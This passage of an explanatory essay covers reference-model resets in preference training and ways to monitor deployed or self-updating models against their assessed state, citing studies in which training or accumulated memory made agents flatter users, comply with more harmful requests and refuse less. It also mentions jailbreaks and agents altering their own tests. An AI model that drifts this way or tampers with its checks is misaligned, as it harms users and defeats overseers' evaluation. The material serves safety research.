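where C is the original model's coverage and η is 1/β. A model that needs six attempts on average, trained with η = 1, gets within 0.1 of the maximum after 18 stages.

That is a strong argument for resets when the reward is right. But the theorem also applies to the flawed reward in the table, which scores flattery highest, so resets would help the model learn to flatter.

### Moving the copy gradually

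Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the model's relative preference for the better answer compared with the reference policy's. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of updating that reference:

- Soft update, at every step: π_ref ← α·π + (1 − α)·π_ref
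- Hard update, every τ steps: π_ref ← π

The soft update averages the two models' weights. With α = 0.6, a value the researchers often used, the original copy's share falls to 0.4⁵, or about 1%, after five steps. In effect, the reference is a sliding one that trails the model by a step or two.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 18.2% with ordinary DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. Resetting the reference model very often could make results worse. In a dialogue test with a smaller model, resetting every 64 steps won 30% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 51%, while resetting every 1,024 steps won 43% and lost 35%.

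Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the original model, which few others report. Their models moved further from the original than ordinary DPO models, but at the same KL divergence they scored better on a combined measure that included helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 assigned those scores to the models' responses to 150 provocative prompts.

### Does safety decline across resets?

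These experiments don't settle the question. Huang and colleagues study reward and coverage, while Ackermann and colleagues study answer quality and reward hacking. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One succeeded every time against every model, and the other had a high success rate throughout, so a decline would have been hard to detect.

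Indirect evidence is mildly reassuring. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers improved reasoning without weakening safety. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* found that such training left alignment comparatively stable from checkpoint to checkpoint. But the second study used a KL anchor in its reinforcement learning, so the stability may depend on the anchor, which a reset moves. A direct experiment would run the same refusal tests on the original model and on the snapshot taken at every reset.

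### When the model changes after its evaluation

A developer who resets the reference model during training can still test the finished model before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that developers lose this option if the model keeps learning from its users. Developers now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, so evaluators test the same weights that users get. If the weights change with use, users end up with a model that evaluators haven't tested.

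The essay uses the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Constant testing only partly solves this, because the model might also learn from the tests. The essay proposes logging what the model learns and limiting how far it may move from its evaluated state before it is evaluated again. Frontier models don't yet learn this way at scale, according to the essay.

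The initiative excludes systems that only store memories, because their weights stay the same and an operator can delete a harmful document. Deletion can help repair these systems. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with memory, attacks succeeded much less often once the researchers removed the accumulated memory. But an evaluation can go out of date even if the weights never change.

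Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They also tested models that change their own weights by training on tasks they set themselves. The share of safe responses, measured every ten steps, trended downwards over 200 steps.

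Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only. They then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests, and repeated the test with extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories. These are results for web-browsing agents:

| Model | Before | With memories | With extra instructions |
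|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the memories was therefore responsible, not the longer prompt. The memories mostly recorded how to complete tasks, which made the agents more inclined to act than to refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents reject harmless requests. All three models in the table are at least a year old, so current models may behave differently.

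The researchers also tested agents every 20 steps as their memories grew. The rate of harmful actions rose quickly and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. A monitor that compared each result with the one 20 steps earlier would have raised an alarm at first and then detected little change, even though the agents remained less safe than at the start.

### One error allowance for a whole series of changes

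In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to get for systems that learn from noisy data, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test.

Testing every change at the 5% level isn't enough. If an agent proposed 40 useless changes and the tests were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 87%. Wu and colleagues instead fix an allowance δ for the whole series and give the k-th test a share of it, for example

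αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests there are. If each test is valid, the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

The method compares each candidate with the version in use, as the Reset policy did in the simulations of medical software. Bio-creep arose in those simulations because the rule allowed small losses. This method requires every change to raise the same fixed score, so with a probability of at least 95% the score never falls. The guarantee covers only that score, so unless refusals are part of it, an agent could pass every test of coding skill while refusing fewer harmful requests after each change.

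Stricter tests also need more data. According to the paper's formula for one simple test, an 80% chance of accepting a two-point improvement requires about 51,000 paired comparisons at the first attempt, 82,000 at the tenth and 113,000 at the hundredth.

In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues report simulations of 40 rounds each. In one setting, when every change that did well in a quick check was accepted, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was no improvement. Their shared-allowance method made no such error in 2,000 runs, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. Separate tests at the 5% level also made no errors, and needed fewer comparisons than the shared allowance. In four other settings, the shared allowance cut the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but the final scores were lower. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with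 no effect rather than harmful ones. So far, the case for a shared allowance is based more on its guarantee than on better results.

The revision also describes a trial on an image classifier. The first proposed change raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 test comparisons, and the method accepted it. The second change had looked 0.4 points better in development, but it showed no gain in the test and the method rejected it. Wu and colleagues now call their earlier, longer learning runs exploratory.

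The guarantee assumes that the agent can't alter the test, the test data or the record of allowance used, and that the conditions of use don't change. The agent's own edits may change those conditions. Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for that effect and a rule to reject any change that is in doubt, but it doesn't prove that the combined system is safe.

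Operators can also lose the guarantee by resetting the allowance. Wu and colleagues warn that the count of tests must carry over when the software restarts. If an operator began a fresh 5% allowance 20 times, the chance of at least one bad change could reach 64%, even though each record showed a limit of 5%.

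## How can a monitor adapt without losing the assessed reference?

A monitor needs recent data to detect new changes, and it needs the assessed reference to show how far the system has moved since people accepted it. Four designs are meant to provide both. They have different weaknesses, and a hospital could use several together.

### Two references side by side

The simplest design compares each week's data with two references, recent data and January's data. Pullu and colleagues defined both versions of their drift test but never ran them on the same data, so their results don't show what could be learned from using both. Suppose the hospital's recent reference is the previous four weeks, and both alarms go off at a drift score of 0.05.

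| Against recent data | Against January | Likely meaning | Example: share of patients aged 75+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | No change large enough to detect | Stays near 20% |
| Alarm | Silent | A new change that leaves the patients close to January's | Falls from 26% back to 20% when the care home closes |
| Silent | Alarm | An old change that has settled, or a slow one that continues | Has stayed at 26% since spring, or has crept up to it |
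| Alarm | Alarm | A new change that leaves the patients far from January's | Jumps from 20% to 30%, or drops from 26% to 14% |

The January score alone would miss the drop from 26% to 14%. The third row needs the most caution because it covers both a harmless care home and a faulty analyser. Plotting the distance from January over time helps separate them. A flat line suggests the change has settled, while a rising one suggests slow drift.

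The second comparison adds false alarms, and its alarm may stay on for years. The hospital could show the distance from January on the weekly chart and call for a new decision only when that distance grows by another 0.05. The amount of computation is a smaller concern. Pullu and colleagues report that using a fixed reference substantially reduced theirs.

### Testing whether error has risen since the assessment

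Both of those scores measure how much the patients have changed, which may have no effect on the classifier's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed testing for harm directly. Their null hypothesis is

R_now ≤ R_assessed + ε

where R_assessed is the model's error rate on data like those used to assess it, R_now is its present error rate, and ε is the largest increase the operator will tolerate. The test has three steps:

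1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error at assessment, using the stored labelled cases. This happens once.
2. Update a lower confidence bound on the present error as new labels arrive.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε.

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, however often people check. Ordinary tests lack this guarantee. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), an ordinary test re-run at the 5% level after every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed.

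Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits. Of the image distortions they applied, only shifting and skewing the digits consistently raised the alarm, although people would probably find those images the easiest to read. When they added fog to photographs in a second experiment, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to raise the alarm. A monitor that compared the images themselves could have raised an alarm for all of these changes.

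Because the test guards against false alarms, it can miss a real increase in errors. Suppose January's classifier missed 100 of 1,000 urgent patients, and the hospital tolerates an increase of five percentage points. The 95% upper bound on January's miss rate is about 11.7%, so the alarm goes off only when the hospital can be confident that the present rate is above 16.7%. If the true rate rose from 10% to 16%, it would exceed the tolerated increase, but the monitor would probably never report it, however many new patients arrived. With 10,000 urgent patients in the January sample, the threshold would be about 15.5%.

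When the data keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average error since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a later bad one. If the classifier misses 10% of urgent patients for a year and then 20%, the average doesn't reach 15% until the bad period has also lasted a year.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the error at each moment instead. Their method works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the error is above a fixed limit ε. After t patients the gambler has

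Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) · … · (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

where zᵢ is 1 if the classifier missed patient i and 0 if it didn't, and λᵢ sets the size of the bet. With a limit of 15% and λ = 0.5, each missed patient multiplies the gambler's money by 1.425 and each detected one by 0.925. At a miss rate of exactly 15% these average out to 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. At 25%, the money typically reaches £20 after about 100 urgent patients. If the miss rate never exceeds 15%, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20.

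A gambler who kept betting this much through a good year would lose nearly everything and take a long time to recover, so the bets should shrink when the evidence is unfavourable. The method allows this as long as each bet depends only on past results.

The monitor also tracks many decision cut-offs at once and drops any whose error is too high. The hospital could therefore adapt the system by switching to a cut-off that flags more patients, while keeping the same limit on missed emergencies. However, the guarantee covers each cut-off separately and doesn't extend to a policy of switching between them.

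### Adapting to a new mix of patients

Other methods adapt the reference itself. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) scores how unusual each new case's outcome is given the model's prediction, then ranks that score among the scores of stored reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and betting on the next one brings no profit. When a second monitor detects a change in the inputs, WATCH starts reweighting the reference cases to resemble the new ones. For example, if the share of older patients rises from 20% to 26%, each older patient in the reference counts 1.3 times and each younger one 0.925 times.

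The combination of alarms helps to identify the cause. An alarm from the input monitor alone suggests a mild shift in the inputs that reweighting has handled. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the reference for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

In one experiment on medical spending data, the mix of cases changed in a way that made the model's prediction intervals more reliable. The unweighted version of WATCH raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH did not. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed in three datasets, WATCH detected the change after 116 to 190 cases on average, compared with 537 to 803 for the test from Podkopaev and Ramdas. The unweighted version was about as fast, so WATCH's speed comes from the ranking method rather than its ability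 to adapt.

Reweighting the reference to match the current patient mix can prevent an alarm when the overall miss rate rises. Suppose that in January the classifier missed 5% of younger urgent patients and 30% of older ones, and that a fifth of urgent patients were older, for an overall miss rate of 10%. If half of urgent patients are now older and the miss rate in each group is unchanged, the overall rate is 17.5%. This is above the 16.7% threshold, so the test from Podkopaev and Ramdas would eventually raise an alarm. A correctly reweighted reference would predict 17.5%, so nothing would look wrong. The reweighted comparison helps show whether the classifier itself has deteriorated, but the hospital is still missing 175 of every 1,000 urgent patients instead of 100, so it should also keep an unweighted comparison with January.

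WATCH also adds new cases to its reference set until the input monitor detects a change, then freezes the set. Slow drift that the input monitor misses can therefore get into the reference. Prinster and colleagues note that one can instead keep the reference cases fixed throughout, which would suit a hospital that wants to preserve January's cases.

### When labels are late or missing

Testing for a rise in a model's error rate requires knowing which predictions were wrong, so late outcomes can delay detection. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this in a simulated mental-health setting. When outcomes were available immediately, a detector raised an alarm soon after the classifier began to deteriorate. With realistic delays of months to years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. Monitoring the inputs didn't help, because it produced few alerts and they were unrelated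 to the amount of drift.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the monitored model will make large errors, then track how many new cases the second model flags. They tested this on US census data, training models on one state's 2014 records and applying them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts with few false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied directly to the predicted errors, detected only 1%. Because the experiment counted any increase in error as harmful, some of the missed shifts may have been small.

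The guarantee against false alarms holds only if wrongly flagged cases don't become more common than they were at assessment, which nobody can check without labels. A bigger danger for the hospital is that the monitor raises no alarm when it should. If a new guideline changed which patients count as urgent, their records would look the same and the second model would flag no more of them than before. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar problem with a popular tool that estimates accuracy from a model's own confidence. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the tool's estimates are typically too optimistic.

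*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies the label-free approach to models that keep adapting to new, unlabelled data. The model changes at every step, and so does the confidence level below which the monitor treats a prediction as a likely error, but the reference stays fixed at the original model's error at assessment. The monitor compares this with the estimated error averaged over every version of the model since monitoring began, so a long good period can delay an alarm here too. With heavily distorted images, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for each of the four adaptation methods tested, and it raised none with normal images. It also detected a model that had adapted so badly that it gave every image the same label. For a system that keeps learning, this approach is better than reweighting because harder cases still count as a rise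 in error.

With a small number of true labels, a monitor no longer needs an untestable assumption. Suppose a language model reads the records of 1,500 urgent patients and estimates that the classifier missed 12% of them. Doctors then review another 100 urgent patients and find that the classifier missed 11, while the language model had counted only 9. Adding the two-point difference gives an estimate of 14%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into the sequential test, and its limit on false alarms holds however poor the machine-made labels are.

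The gain in speed was modest. In an image experiment with one true label and 15 machine-made ones per step, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, while the method using only true labels raised one at 800. A fully label-free method raised no alarm before the experiment ended. These settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer. The software library in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a similar monitor for weekly batches, though its guarantee is approximate and requires enough human labels in every batch.

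If a language model does the labelling, its developer may change it without notice. To detect such changes, Li has the current version of the model re-score, at regular intervals, a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. A change in the monitored product can't affect these examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the scoring model. With 200 examples and one re-scoring for every five new items, the method detected a real version update in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. The whole monitor cost about 64% as much as having the stronger scoring model check every item. With only 50 examples and a quarter of the re-scoring, the monitor wrongly attributed a larger, simulated change in scoring to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

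### A cumulative drift allowance

A third design permits resets but limits how far they can move the baseline from January in total. BAC and BABR, the approval policies for medical software, instead limit the expected number of bad approvals.

Suppose the hospital allows its sodium reference to move by a total of 0.5 standard deviations. Each monthly reset moves it by 0.08, as with the faulty analyser. After six resets it has moved by 0.48. A seventh would bring the total to 0.56, so the hospital must fully reassess the classifier instead. If the classifier passes, the reassessment data become the new assessed reference and the total returns to zero.

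By that point the readings are 0.56 standard deviations from January's, because the allowance limits how far the reference can move, not the drift in the readings. A hospital that wanted to keep the readings within 0.5 of January's would have to schedule the reassessment after the sixth reset, when only 0.02 of the allowance remained.

The allowance should also use a drift score whose steps add up to at least the total distance, such as the shift in the mean or the total variation distance. The population stability index (PSI) does not meet this condition. A single shift of 0.5 standard deviations gives a PSI of about 0.25, but a reset after a shift of 0.08 standard deviations uses only 0.0064. A PSI allowance of 0.25 would therefore permit 39 such resets, for a total shift of more than three standard deviations.

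Even with a suitable score, changes that cancel out use up the allowance, and so does random variation. With 500 patients in each sample and no drift, two samples differ by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, so the hospital would exhaust the allowance after about ten resets.

Recording whether each step went up or down solves both problems for a single measurement. But if the hospital compares each new reference sample with the previous one, the signed steps add up to the difference between the latest sample and January's, which it could get from one direct comparison. It should apply the 0.5 limit to that direct distance while it still has the January data. The running total is useful when the old data are gone, and it discourages frequent resets.

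### Full reassessment at fixed intervals

The first three designs can fail if the monitor misses a change. The fourth requires a full reassessment on a set date, even without an alarm. The hospital collects recent cases with confirmed outcomes and runs both January's version and the current one on them. It checks the current version against the original acceptance criterion and reviews every reset since the last assessment. Unlike a scheduled reset, this is a test the classifier can fail. If it passes, the hospital adopts a new assessed reference and keeps the old one, as the WMO has kept its 1961–1990 climate normals.

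Confirming outcomes takes the most work. The hospital needs about 250 urgent patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85 with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If one patient in ten is urgent, staff have to check about 2,500 records, including those of patients the classifier cleared, because any emergencies it missed are among them.

Faults can also go unnoticed between scheduled reassessments. With yearly reassessments, a fault that no monitor detects will last six months on average before the hospital has a chance to find it. Reassessing twice as often halves that delay but doubles the work. A schedule therefore works best as a backstop, where an alarm or a used-up allowance can trigger an earlier reassessment.

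### Objections to keeping the original reference

The original assessment may have been wrong. Suppose January's test cases were unusually hard and the hospital recorded a miss rate of 15% when the true rate was 10%. A tolerance of five points then allows a rise to 20%, twice the true starting rate. The upper bound in the sequential test allows for chance error in January's sample, but not for unrepresentative patients or wrong labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the relative limit can be replaced with an absolute one, which works like the floor in an acceptance criterion and doesn't depend on January's result. Full reassessment is the design most likely to reveal the mistake, since two references and a drift allowance both measure only change from January and so retain the error.

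Labels can also become outdated. If a new guideline widens the definition of an urgent patient, some cases that doctors correctly labelled as non-urgent in January would now count as urgent. Li notes the same weakness in a fixed set of human scores and suggests refreshing it periodically. The hospital could ask doctors to relabel January's cases under the new guideline and recalculate January's miss rate from the saved predictions. This updates the standard without changing the patients or the model version. Monitors that compare only patients' ages or sodium readings don't have this problem because they don't use labels.

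A third objection is that the hospital may have to delete patient data. The designs differ a good deal in what they need to keep:

- The test from Podkopaev and Ramdas needs only one number from January, the upper bound on the error.
- Total variation and the PSI need only the share of patients in each group.
- A drift allowance needs only the running total.
- WATCH and the method from Schirmer and colleagues need individual cases, because they keep reweighting them or testing the changing model on them.

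A hospital that expects to delete records should first calculate these summaries for every feature it might later want to check, because a table of patients' ages can't show whether diabetes has become more common. If the hospital keeps January's model, it can still run that model on new patients in a reassessment after the old records are gone.

Finally, a fixed comparison might block real improvements if the hospital treated distance from January as a fault, because a better classifier gives different answers. The sequential error tests avoid this by raising an alarm only when error increases. However, they protect only January's level, so an improved classifier could lose all its gains without an alarm. To prevent that, the hospital would need to apply a best-so-far rule at each update.

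With two references, the hospital should treat an alarm against the January reference as a reason to check performance, not to reject the update. A drift allowance needs more care because improvements would use it up as fast as faults do. For a score with a clear good and bad direction, such as sensitivity, the hospital could count only losses against the allowance. Patients' ages have no such direction, so even a harmless change in them would use up some of the allowance and bring the next full reassessment closer.
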